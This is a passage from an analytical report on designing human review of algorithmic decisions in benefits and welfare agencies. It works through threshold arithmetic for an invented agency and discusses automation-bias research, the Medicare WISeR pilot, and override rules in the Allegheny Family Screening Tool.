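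Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, applies a similar rule through private contractors. Since January 2026, technology companies in six states have reviewed requests to cover certain procedures under a pilot called WISeR. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a clinician to conduct a medical review before a company declines to affirm coverage. It sets no such condition for approvals.

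Some bad outcomes fall outside that protection. A company can dismiss a request because the patient's identifier is invalid, without anyone considering whether the patient needs the treatment. Medicare denies a claim if the provider bills without prior authorisation and does not send the medical records within 45 days of being asked for them. An agency that adopts the asymmetric rule should therefore list every way a case can end badly for the person, including dismissals and missed deadlines.

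WISeR's clinicians also check refusals on behalf of companies that may profit from them, because the companies earn a share of the spending they avert (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS can withhold payments or end a contract over inaccurate determinations. Even so, in March CMS wrote to the contractor in Washington state about "denial patterns that raise questions".

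HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months of the pilot, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, relative to other states. The researchers could not say whether the care no longer provided was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped requesting authorization, and a review triggered only by a proposed refusal cannot protect a patient whose doctor never sent a request.

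It is not always obvious which outcome is favourable. Closing an Employment Insurance recalculation leaves the payment unchanged, and the worst case in the Government of Canada's assessment is that a person who was due a higher benefit doesn't get it. The assessment reports that the model accurately identifies unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%". If this means that 90% of the claims it labels unchanged are labelled correctly, then one in ten of those claims would have changed. Officials manually check a random selection of them, a sensible precaution given the roughly 300,000 recalculations a year.

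The invented agency has the opposite problem. Automatically renewing an overpaid award pleases the claimant at first but leaves her with a larger debt the next year. If she reported her income correctly, the agency could agree not to reclaim any overpayment caused by its automation.

### The break-even threshold

The agency's fraud score estimates *p*, the probability that a renewal contains a material overpayment. A renewal is worth reviewing if the expected benefit of the review is greater than its cost. All figures in this calculation are invented.

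A review costs $60 in staff time and puts a burden of $30 on the claimant, who has to find documents and perhaps take time off work. It finds 75% of the overpayments that exist, and correcting one is worth $1,200. A review of a renewal that does contain an overpayment is therefore worth 0.75 × $1,200 = $900 on average. The break-even probability, *p\**, is the point where benefit equals cost:

900*p* = 90, so *p\** = 90/900 = 10%

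The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never find an overpayment that isn't there. Suppose they do so in 5% of correct cases, and that each wrong finding costs the claimant $1,200 in lost benefit and the effort of an appeal. The expected harm is $60 for every correct case reviewed. A renewal is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the equation becomes:

900*p* = 90 + 60(1 − *p*), so 960*p* = 150 and *p\** = 15.6%

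Accounting for wrong findings raises the threshold by more than half. Review quality matters just as much. If reviewers found only 50% of overpayments, the break-even probability would be 22.7%, so an agency with worse reviewers should open fewer files.

The $1,200 benefit is the figure most open to argument. It has to represent what an accurate award is worth to the public, not simply the money recovered, because the claimant loses whatever the agency recovers. Senior officials should make this political judgement openly rather than leave it to whoever configures the software.

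The $60 of harm is also an average. Of every 20 people reviewed with a correct award, 19 suffer no wrong finding and one loses $1,200, or possibly her home. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal body that studies administrative procedure, Karanicolas (2024) argues that risk assessment handles some structural harms better than harms to individuals, and works better when harms are predictable and easy to quantify. He advises agencies to consider worst cases even when they seem unlikely. The invented agency could, for example, limit how much it deducts from anyone's payments each month, whatever the equation implies about reviews.

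The threshold applies only to selecting renewals for review. A claimant who scores 3% and whose award is about to end still gets a review, even if the review would not pay for itself.

### Why the marginal case matters

In band A, 35% of renewals contain an overpayment, far above the 15.6% threshold. In band B the share is 8.75%, below even the simpler 10% threshold. A band's average is a poor guide to the cases near its edges, so these figures are not enough to justify reviewing all of band A and none of band B. The table divides both bands by score.

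| Part of band | Renewals | Overpaid | Share overpaid | Net value of review, ignoring wrong findings | Net value, counting wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper half | 1,000 | 550 | 55% | +$405,000 | +$378,000 |
| A, lower half | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | +$45,000 | −$6,000 |
| B, top quarter | 2,000 | 280 | 14% | +$72,000 | −$31,200 |
| B, the rest | 6,000 | 420 | 7% | −$162,000 | −$496,800 |

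*All figures invented.*

A band's average can hide which of its cases are worth reviewing. Reviewing all of band A has a net value of $372,000, but reviewing only the upper half would be worth $6,000 more, because reviews in the lower half do slightly more harm than good. If reviewers made no wrong findings, the top quarter of band B would be worth reviewing even though the band as a whole would not.

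An agency considering a lower threshold should therefore look only at the cases the change would add. Even if 35% of its current reviews find something, it cannot infer from that rate whether the next hundred would be worthwhile.

### Scores that mean what they appear to mean

The break-even threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that among renewals with a score of 20%, about 20% contain an overpayment. A model can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If only 8% of those renewals contained an overpayment, the agency would still review all of them, and each review would cost about $145 in time, burden and harm for an expected benefit of $72 (invented figures).

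Under-sampling, a common training method, distorts scores in this way. When an outcome is rare, developers may train the model on all the rare cases and only a fraction of the others. Das and colleagues note that a peer review of Canada's visa model discusses this technique because refusals made up a relatively small share of cases. The distortion does no harm when the scores are only used to rank applications, but it matters a great deal when a threshold is supposed to be a probability.

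Suppose the invented agency trained its model on all 2,000 overpaid renewals from a past year and 2,000 of the 98,000 correct ones. Overpayments would make up half the training data instead of 2%, so the model would overstate the odds of overpayment by a factor of 49. A raw score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would correspond to true odds of 9 to 49, a probability of 15.5%, which is just short of the threshold.

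To check calibration, the agency can group renewals by score, review a random selection from each group and compare the results with the scores. It should allow for reviewers' mistakes, since an ordinary review misses a quarter of overpayments and reports some that do not exist.

### How many reviews the staff can do

In this invented example, the agency has two reviewers with 1,500 hours each, or 3,000 hours a year in total. At 45 minutes per case, reviewing band A takes 1,500 hours, and reviewing bands A and B together takes 7,500. If managers required review of both bands, the reviewers would have 18 minutes per case.

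Eighteen minutes may be enough to read the score and glance at the file, but probably not to obtain a bank statement and compare it with the payslips. Reviewers might not find more overpayments with shorter reviews, either. In 3,000 hours, they can spend 45 minutes on each of 4,000 renewals, which covers band A and the top quarter of band B. Those renewals contain 980 overpayments, and at a 75% success rate the reviewers would find 735. Bands A and B together contain 1,400, so reviewers would have to find at least 53% of them in 18-minute reviews to match that. The shorter reviews would also involve 6,000 more people, and rushed reviewers would probably make more wrong findings.

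When reviewers have more cases than they have time for, the agency should raise the threshold and keep the length of a review fixed. The renewals that fall below the new threshold then go ahead without review, and the agency can count them and defend that decision. If it shortens the reviews instead, its official figures will still list every case as reviewed.

WISeR's first months show what happens when a deadline does not match capacity. Its contractors are supposed to decide within three days, but by 6 February, 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, according to Hanson. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The New Jersey contractor said it had resolved most of the causes of its backlog. If a benefits agency had a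 similar backlog, continuing payments would at least protect people while they waited.

### Random review below the threshold

Like DWP with its advances model, the agency needs to review a random sample of low-scoring cases to learn what the model misses. A computer should choose the sample so that nobody can skip the difficult files.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency samples 900 of the 90,000 renewals in band C. The band contains 600 overpayments, which the agency doesn't know, so the sample should include about 6. Finding 6 would give the correct estimate of 600, but the sample could easily include 3 or 10 by chance. Even with 6, the 95% confidence interval for the whole band is roughly 220 to 1,300 overpayments.

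That range is wide but still useful. It would rule out both 5,000 overpayments in band C and a vendor's claim that the model misses almost none. A sample of 3,600 that found 24 overpayments would narrow the range to about 380 to 890, but it would take 2,700 of the agency's 3,000 hours. If the sample of 900 found none, the band could still plausibly contain about 300.

Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem here than in band A. If they wrongly find an overpayment in 5% of correct cases, they will report about 45 false ones among the 894 correct renewals in the sample, and perhaps 4 or 5 of the 6 real ones. The agency would conclude that band C had far more overpayments than it does. A second official should therefore check every finding independently before the agency counts it or asks the claimant for money. Reviewers also need to spend longer than usual on each case if they are to find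 all 6.

Random reviews fail the break-even test badly. They cost 900 × $90 = $81,000, and the claimants bear $27,000 of that although nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. The reviews are justified because every other number in this section depends on knowing what the model misses. Since their purpose is measurement, the agency should keep the burden on claimants low, for example by checking records it already holds before asking anyone for documents.

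### Choosing cases by what a person can add

A threshold on the score doesn't account for whether a reviewer would do better than the model. A machine-learning method called learning to defer takes this into account. The developer collects past cases in which the model's answer, a person's answer and the truth are all known. A program then learns which kinds of case to leave to the model and which to hand to a person, based on the errors each tends to make and the cost of the person's time.

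Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is wrong about 12% of claimants who share custody of a child and 12% of those with several small jobs. Reviewers are wrong about 4% of the custody cases, because a phone call usually settles them, but about 20% of the cases with several jobs. An ordinary uncertainty threshold treats the two groups alike. Learning to defer would send only the custody cases to reviewers, who would lower the error rate by 8 percentage points. If each error costs $1,200, that saves an average of $96 per case, slightly more than the $90 cost of a review.

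Learning to defer needs data that most agencies lack. Reviewers normally see only flagged cases, so there is little evidence of how they would handle the rest, and what the program learned about last year's staff may not apply to this year's. The method also minimises average error, but a claimant with several jobs is entitled to have a person consider her case before her award ends, even if the model is right more often. An agency can therefore use the method to add reviews but not to remove mandatory ones. If reviewers do badly on a whole class of cases, it is usually better to train them than to drop the review.

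Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty differently. Instead of one answer, it produces a set of answers that will include the true one in a chosen proportion of cases, such as 90%. It can be added to almost any model. Take a model like the one in Employment Insurance, which predicts whether recalculating a claim will increase the benefit, decrease it or leave it unchanged, and suppose the following (invented) figures:

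1. The agency sets aside 999 finished claims that it did not use to train the model and whose true outcomes it knows.
2. For each claim, it notes the probability the model gave to the outcome that turned out to be true.
3. It finds the cutoff that 900 of the 999 probabilities meet or exceed. Here the cutoff is 30%.
4. For a new claim, it keeps every outcome to which the model gives at least 30%.

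If a new claim gets 96% for "no change", only that outcome remains, and the agency can close the recalculation. If another claim gets 62% for "no change" and 33% for "increase", both outcomes remain, and an official should review the claim because the person may be owed money. If the agency had used only the most likely outcome, it would have closed both claims.

The 90% guarantee holds only on average, and only if new claims come from the same population as the 999. A change in benefit rules can invalidate it immediately. Even when it holds, it can offer almost no protection against a rare problem. Across 100,000 renewals, it allows 10,000 mistakes, which could include all 2,000 overpayments. The usual remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each outcome or group of claimants, but that requires enough finished cases of each kind, and the random sample from band C would supply only about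 6 overpayments.

### One threshold, unequal errors

Applying the same threshold to everyone can produce very different error rates between groups, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. In the invented agency, 80,000 claimants have steady wages and 20,000 have irregular earnings. Irregular earners have more overpayments, mostly because their income changes after they report it.

| | Steady wages | Irregular earnings |
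|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| With an overpayment | 1,000 (1.25%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Above the 15.6% threshold | 400 | 600 |
| Of those, with an overpayment | 220 (55%) | 330 (55%) |
| Correct renewals sent to review | 180 of 79,000 (0.23%) | 270 of 19,000 (1.4%) |
| Overpayments missed | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |

*All figures invented.*

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, since 55% of flagged renewals in each contain an overpayment. But among people whose awards are correct, irregular earners are about six times as likely as steady earners to go through a review. Adjusting the model to remove this difference would involve a tradeoff, because when two groups have different base rates, a model that makes mistakes generally can't have equally reliable flags and equal false positive and false negative rates in both.

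The agency could set a higher threshold for irregular earners, which would reduce their false positives but miss more of their overpayments. If the groups differed by ethnicity or disability instead of earnings, separate thresholds might also be unlawful. Asking why the base rates differ is often better than adjusting the threshold. If irregular earners are overpaid because the agency asks about income only once a year, asking monthly by text message might prevent more overpayments than reviews could find at any threshold.

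The recorded base rates may be wrong. An agency that has investigated one group more heavily will have found more errors there, and a model trained on those findings will score that group higher. Canada's visa rules carry a similar risk because IRCC bases some of them on how often officers approved similar applications in the past. If officers were too strict with some applicants, similar people would not get automatic approval and would wait longer. Reviewing random cases from each group would help an agency distinguish real differences from those created by its own investigations.

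### The invented agency's triggers and hours

With the threshold at 15.6%, reviews triggered by the score take up only a quarter of the reviewers' time. The agency can spend most of the rest on problems the score would miss.

| Trigger | Cases a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15.6% or more | 1,000 | 750 |
| Adverse decision in prospect for another reason | 400 | 300 |
| Evidence conflict | 600 | 450 |
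| Missing or stale data | 300 | 225 |
| Uncertain score, or a case unlike the training data | 200 | 150 |
| Request by the claimant | 300 | 225 |
| Random selection from band C | 900 | 675 |
| Total | 3,700 | 2,775 |

*All figures invented. A case that meets several conditions counts once, in the first row that applies.*

The remaining 225 hours allow for second checks and for cases that take longer than 45 minutes. If more cases arrive than the reviewers can handle, the agency can raise the score threshold, since the only consequence is that it renews some awards without review. It can't postpone reviews of the decisions in the second row until after they take effect.

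## Organising the review so that the reviewer judges independently

The invented agency allows 45 minutes for each review. The review protects the woman with the matching payslips only if the official reaches an independent finding, one the official could defend from the file without the algorithm's score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of research on AI risks, reports that how much people rely on automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An agency has a good deal of control over all three.

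### From assignment to signature

Suppose the woman's renewal scored above the 15.6% threshold. Her review could go as follows (invented procedure and timings):

1. **Assignment.** Software gives the file to an official who has not worked on it before. The queue mixes high scores with random selections and other cases, and nothing on the file shows which kind it is.
2. **Reading, 25 minutes.** The file opens without the score or flag. The official has to answer a neutral question, "Was this award correct?", and can phone the claimant or her employer.
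3. **Provisional finding, 5 minutes.** The official records "correct", "overpaid" or "cannot tell yet" and lists the evidence. The software locks this entry.
4. **Output, 10 minutes.** The flag appears with any details the official can check. If it mentions a second employer, the official looks for missing payslips.
5. **Final finding and signature, 5 minutes.** The form opens with the official's own provisional finding. To change it, the official must cite evidence in the file, and the score does not count. The official can clear the case without a manager's approval, or keep it open to get more evidence while payments continue.

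Some triggers can't be hidden. If the claimant asked for the review or her payslips contradict a tax record, the official will see that in the file.

### Showing the output first

In public agencies, the software usually displays its assessment first and the official then confirms or modifies it, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Officials who use RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Spanish police followed VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit cited by the EDPS. These rates could reflect good tools or inattentive officials.

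An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives a better idea of how seeing an output first affects people. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. The participants did timed sums, which represented work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

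Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to see a fair model's grades and 477 to see a generic model's. They warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones. Those who saw no grades favoured women, those who saw the fair grades showed no such preference, and those who saw the generic grades discriminated against women and Italians. Yet even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Reviewers can therefore often reject an algorithm's output and still pick up its bias, so a low agreement rate does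 not prove that they judge independently.

The experiment took place online, with stakes of a few euros and no public officials, although the EDPS describes it as a field experiment. The follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals may be more relevant to agencies. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An agency that wants officials to clear wrong flags should therefore say so in its instructions.

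### Asking for a provisional finding first

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, directly tested the order of judgment and advice with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees worked through 12 classroom scenarios with written AI recommendations, half of them sound and half containing a plausible error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

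| | Own answer first | AI advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer after sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Answering before seeing the advice made trainees much less likely to follow it when it was bad. When the advice was sound, answering first did no statistically significant harm, though the study was not designed to rule out a small effect.

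Agudo and colleagues found that the benefit of judging before seeing an AI's assessment did not last. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness testimony, and a fictitious AI system contradicted the testimony in the third. Of those who judged this case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right. They then saw the assessment and had to confirm or modify their own judgement, and only 43.2% were right. Among people who saw the AI's assessment first, 34.2% were right at the same step, which was not significantly different from 43.2%.

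Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright (16.7%), while about 45% chose a "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between the testimony and the AI's assessment. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no significant difference in accuracy once participants had seen the AI's errors.

The wording of the last step may explain part of the difference between the studies. Yan's trainees finished by giving their own answer again, while the participants in the Spanish experiments finished by confirming or modifying the AI's. Neither study isolates this effect, but an agency could easily have the final form ask first for the official's own finding.

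Officials may be harder to mislead than students or paid volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies with clearer bias used online workers who had an incentive to finish quickly and no stake in the answer.

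Even after a provisional finding, it may be better not to show the output if it is wrong too often. Among Yan's trainees who answered first, 19.5% of answers changed from wrong to right after sound advice, and 10.3% changed from right to wrong after misleading advice. If a share *w* of an agency's outputs is wrong and the same rates apply, showing them improves accuracy only when:

0.195(1 − *w*) > 0.103*w*, so *w* < 65%

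Showing the flag would help on balance above the invented agency's threshold, where 45% of flagged awards are correct, but would do more harm than good in the lower half of band A, where 85% are correct. Benefits officials will have different rates from trainee teachers, but an agency can measure its own officials' rates by comparing their provisional and final findings.

### Withholding the output

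A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested withholding an algorithm's risk assessment from the judge in real bail hearings. At each hearing, the judge decided whether to release the arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the hearings in which the judge received the assessment and its recommendation.

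The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where it was provided. In the 943 cases without it, the judge's decisions matched what the tool would have recommended 69.9% of the time, so the recommendation had some influence, but it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended.

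Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done without that condition. Random assignment made the two groups of cases comparable, so the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates without knowing either rate. The results are interim and come from one county, but they fit the wider literature. Dyevre (2026) reviews that literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

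An agency may therefore lose little by hiding a risk score that has already been used to select the case. Hiding a database match makes less sense, because the official needs to check the matched record. The invented agency could withhold the score permanently and reveal any match after the provisional finding.

Withholding only the reason for a flag is much worse. Gaudeul and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case in which an automated system led to discrimination in suspensions and investigations. According to published accounts, officials reviewed the flagged families without knowing why the system had flagged them. Those accounts are weaker evidence than an official finding, and they do not establish how many families officials would have cleared if they had known the reasons.

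An official who knows that a family is under suspicion, but not why, has nothing specific to check and may keep looking until something seems wrong. DWP avoids this problem with its advances model because employees can't tell which referrals came from the model. If an agency can't hide that a case was flagged, it should give the official a reason that can be checked.

### Explanations and confidence figures

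Explanations can make wrong outputs more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a machine's recommendation. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Expertise may not protect reviewers from over-relying on an algorithm. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public answered questions about tutoring, and both groups made more mistakes when the AI's suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion came with no reasoning or highlighting, tutors erred 66% of the time and the public 76%. When it came with written reasoning alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance.

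The EDPS cites a more favourable 2023 study, in which explanations could reduce over-reliance, especially when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and accuracy earned a real reward. It also cites earlier work in which explanations increased over-reliance.

A useful explanation probably has to make the output easier to check. An official can check "The employer reported $400 more than the March payslip" by comparing the two figures, but no document in the file could disprove "Irregular earnings raised this claimant's risk." Even an accurate explanation may not be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see on screen how gender and nationality had affected each grade, but the discriminatory grades still influenced them.

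There is less evidence on confidence figures. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends displaying them with each output. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted reoffending, learned that a computer program was right 68% of the time, and then saw its prediction. Few changed their answers. Knowing the program's error rate may have made them more cautious, but they had also answered before seeing its prediction, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

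A precise figure can also mislead when it measures something other than what the official assumes. An official who sees "90%" will probably take it as the chance of an overpayment, but if the developers under-sampled correct awards, the true chance could be 15.5%. The invented agency could instead state that 45 of every 100 flagged awards turn out to be correct. RisCanvi's users do not see the equivalent figure. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

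The official's confidence is also an unreliable guide to mistakes. Yan's trainees reported average confidence of about 77% when they were right and 64% when they were wrong. If an agency rechecked only the findings its officials doubted, it would miss many of their mistakes.

### Working conditions

Even a well-designed form won't help an official who has no time to use it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that AI improved performance overall but that automation bias occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to tell. It appeared to make the bias more severe, as people's answers moved closer to the AI's incorrect answers.

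The EDPS's 2025 paper and its checklist recommend several protections. The table turns them into rules for the invented agency.

| Working rule | How the agency applies it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the workload | At most nine reviews a day, with no other duties during a review | Limited experimental support on time pressure from *Stuck on Suggestions*; the limit itself is only recommended |
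| Train officials on known failures | Each official works through 20 old flags that proved wrong, and repeats the exercise when the model changes | Some experimental support, from research on process control cited by the EDPS |
| Record a finding before showing the output | The software locks the provisional finding | Experimental support from Yan; Agudo and colleagues found no lasting benefit |
| Use an independent second reviewer | Another official examines the file without seeing the first finding | Recommended |
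| Rotate staff and allow recovery time | Officials change tasks regularly and take a break after distressing cases | Recommended |
| Give officials authority to stop the system | Either reviewer can halt all action based on a suspect data source | Recommended |

*Invented agency, invented rules.*

The checklist is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions. It cites no experiments for these items, though some hardly need any. The daily limit has to remain a maximum, because if managers treat nine reviews as a target, officials will rush the difficult cases, as Robodebt's staff did.

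Adding a second reviewer is the most expensive protection, and the EDPS describes two ways to organise it. In a sequential check, the second official sees the first official's finding and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, the officials judge without knowing each other's findings, so neither influences the other.

At the error rates used to set the threshold, the invented agency's officials would report about 435 overpayments among the 1,000 renewals above it, and about 22 of those findings would be wrong. A second official who was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would repeat only about one of those 22 errors. In practice, the second official would probably repeat more of them, because both reviews would rely on the same faulty records.

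The second official would also disagree with about 125 of the 435 findings, and about 103 of those would be real overpayments. The agency therefore can't drop every disputed finding, and the checklist calls for a documented tie-breaker.

Checking all 435 findings would take about 326 hours, but the agency has only 225 to spare. It could reserve parallel checks for findings that would end an award or create a large debt. It should also give the second official some files that the first official cleared. Otherwise the second official would know that every file had a finding against the claimant.

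When the same fault affects many cases, someone needs the authority to act on more than one case at a time. Suppose a reviewer notices that three flags in one morning came from an employer's wage file that the agency had imported twice. Clearing them helps three people, but the error may have produced dozens more flags. The checklist recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an official pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. At the invented agency, payments would continue during the pause while a named manager traced the fault.

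An HMRC official who noticed that several Belfast families had come home through Dublin would have needed this kind of authority, because clearing one family's case would not have restored payments to the others. If officials must often intervene to prevent harm, the checklist advises against using the system until the agency has fixed it.

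## Overriding the output

The official reviewing the woman's renewal has compared her payslips with the income on her award, found that they match, and wants to clear the flag. Clearing it would be an override, because an authorised person would be departing from the algorithm's output. The agency needs a rule for when officials may override an output and what they must record.

### What an override rule has to settle

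The rule must first specify who may override the output. The official who read the file knows the case best, but a supervisor sees more cases and may notice that one official clears nearly every case. If only supervisors can override the output, every disagreement has to wait for a supervisor.

An override policy must also state whether officials may change the output in both directions or only one. Some agencies allow changes only towards the more cautious outcome, but which outcome is more cautious depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. In child protection, a needless investigation frightens a family, while a missed one can leave a child in danger. At the invented agency, payments continue during a review, so wrongly clearing a flag wastes public money, while wrongly upholding it deprives a claimant of her income.

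Officials also need to know which grounds justify an override. Four are plausible: the output rests on wrong data, the official has a relevant fact the model lacked, the decision serves an aim the model does not measure, or the system has a known fault. Simply disagreeing with the score is a poor ground because nobody else can check it.

Finally, the agency has to decide whether an override needs a written reason and someone's approval. These decisions can change the results more than the other choices do.

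### When only rejection takes effort

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends cases for immigration officials to act on. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and described in 2024, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office says that a person remains responsible for each decision. Even if that is so, an official with many cases to clear in a short time has a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, because accepting them requires no explanation.

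The invented agency's figures show how much damage this could do. Of the 1,000 renewals above its threshold, 550 contain an overpayment. Officials reviewing all 1,000 would report 435 overpayments, about 22 of them wrongly, and clear the other 565 renewals. Suppose that clearing a flag requires a written reason but upholding it takes one click, so officials uphold one in five of the flags they would otherwise have cleared.

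| | Same effort either way | Reason needed only to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Flags upheld | 435 | 548 |
| Real overpayments among them | 413 | 440 |
| Claimants wrongly found overpaid | 22 | 108 |

*All figures invented. Rows are rounded.*

The agency finds 27 more overpayments and wrongly accuses 86 more people. It would also struggle to notice the problem, because officials now uphold 54.8% of flags and 55% of the flagged renewals contain an overpayment. A manager comparing the two totals would conclude that the reviews were working very well.

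Requiring a reason for both results removes this particular incentive. It should add little work, since the 45-minute review already sets aside five minutes for a final finding that cites evidence. The two findings can still need different levels of approval, and an agency may sensibly ask for a second opinion before it does something harmful and hard to reverse.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

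Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has one of the best-documented override rules. Its child-welfare office receives reports about children and must investigate any that allege abuse as state law defines it. For other reports, such as those about neglect or truancy, the office's call screeners and their supervisors choose whether to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide.

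The tool uses county records about everyone named in a report, including earlier child-welfare contact and time in jail. It estimates how likely a court is to remove each child from home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, but the county dropped that prediction because it meant a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

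Most scores have no set consequence. At the two ends of the scale, a protocol replaces the number and sets a default. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the conditions in April 2024, in a summary of research on such tools:

| | High-risk protocol | Low-risk protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 18 to 20 | 1 to 12 |
| Children in the household | At least one younger than 16 | All aged 7 or older |
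| What the screener sees | The protocol's name, with no number | The protocol's name, with no number |
| Default | Investigate | Do not investigate |
| Who may override | An intake supervisor | An intake supervisor |

Other accounts differ on two details. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) gives the age condition for the high-risk protocol as 16 or under, so a household whose youngest child is exactly 16 would qualify under that wording but not the other. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) reports that a screener needs a supervisor's approval to reject a high-risk default but not a low-risk one. If so, it is easier to investigate against the tool's advice than to decline to investigate against it.

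The rules have changed several times. Until November 2018, the county had no low-risk protocol, and the highest scores were labelled "mandatory screen-in" even though a supervisor could refuse the screen-in. The low-risk protocol at first covered only scores up to 10 in households where every child was at least 12. The county widened it in October 2019. The 2024 conditions are the latest detailed ones in the county's research summaries. Allegheny County's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as a support for professional judgement and gives no thresholds or override rules.

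### How often staff departed from the defaults

Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the early mandatory screen-ins, according to a 2018 study that the county cites. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, put the share at 34% for August 2016 to December 2017. They counted each child in a report separately and left out the reports that staff had to investigate by law, which may explain the difference.

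The counts published by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince imply that, from October 2019, staff declined to investigate 928 of 5,113 children (18%) under the high-risk protocol and investigated 339 of 1,741 (19%) under the low-risk protocol. Not all of these decisions were at staff's discretion, because the county had begun to investigate most new reports about families with an open case, whatever the score. The true override rate was therefore probably somewhat higher for the high-risk default and lower for the low-risk one.

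The same evaluation also allows a comparison of a score with a default. It calculates what each child's score would have been before the tool existed and adjusts for differences in the children and reports.

| Category | What the screener received | Investigated before the tool | Investigated from October 2019 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | A default not to investigate | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 |
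| Low | A number | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 |
| Medium | A number | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 |
| High | A number | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 |
| High-risk protocol | A default to investigate | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 |

*Changes calculated before rounding.*

Children with high scores but no protocol were about as likely to be investigated as before. When the process involved a default and a supervisor's approval, the rate rose by 21 points. Part of that increase may be due to the scores themselves, since the children in the bottom row had the highest ones, or to other policies the county changed over the same years. Still, the last two rows make it hard to believe that the information alone caused the increase.

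Some of the effect may arise because disagreeing with the tool takes extra work. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of interviews with screeners, some were reluctant to do that work or felt pressure to follow the tool. They also knew little about how it produced its scores, and a few reran it with slightly different data to find out.

### What staff did when the scores were wrong

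During the tool's first 17 months, a fault distorted some of its scores. Database queries returned zeros instead of the correct counts, so the model sometimes missed parts of a family's history. Most of the affected scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off, and some reports wrongly gained or lost the mandatory label.

The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used it to test whether staff could tell when a score was wrong. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch, all cases in which staff had a real choice.

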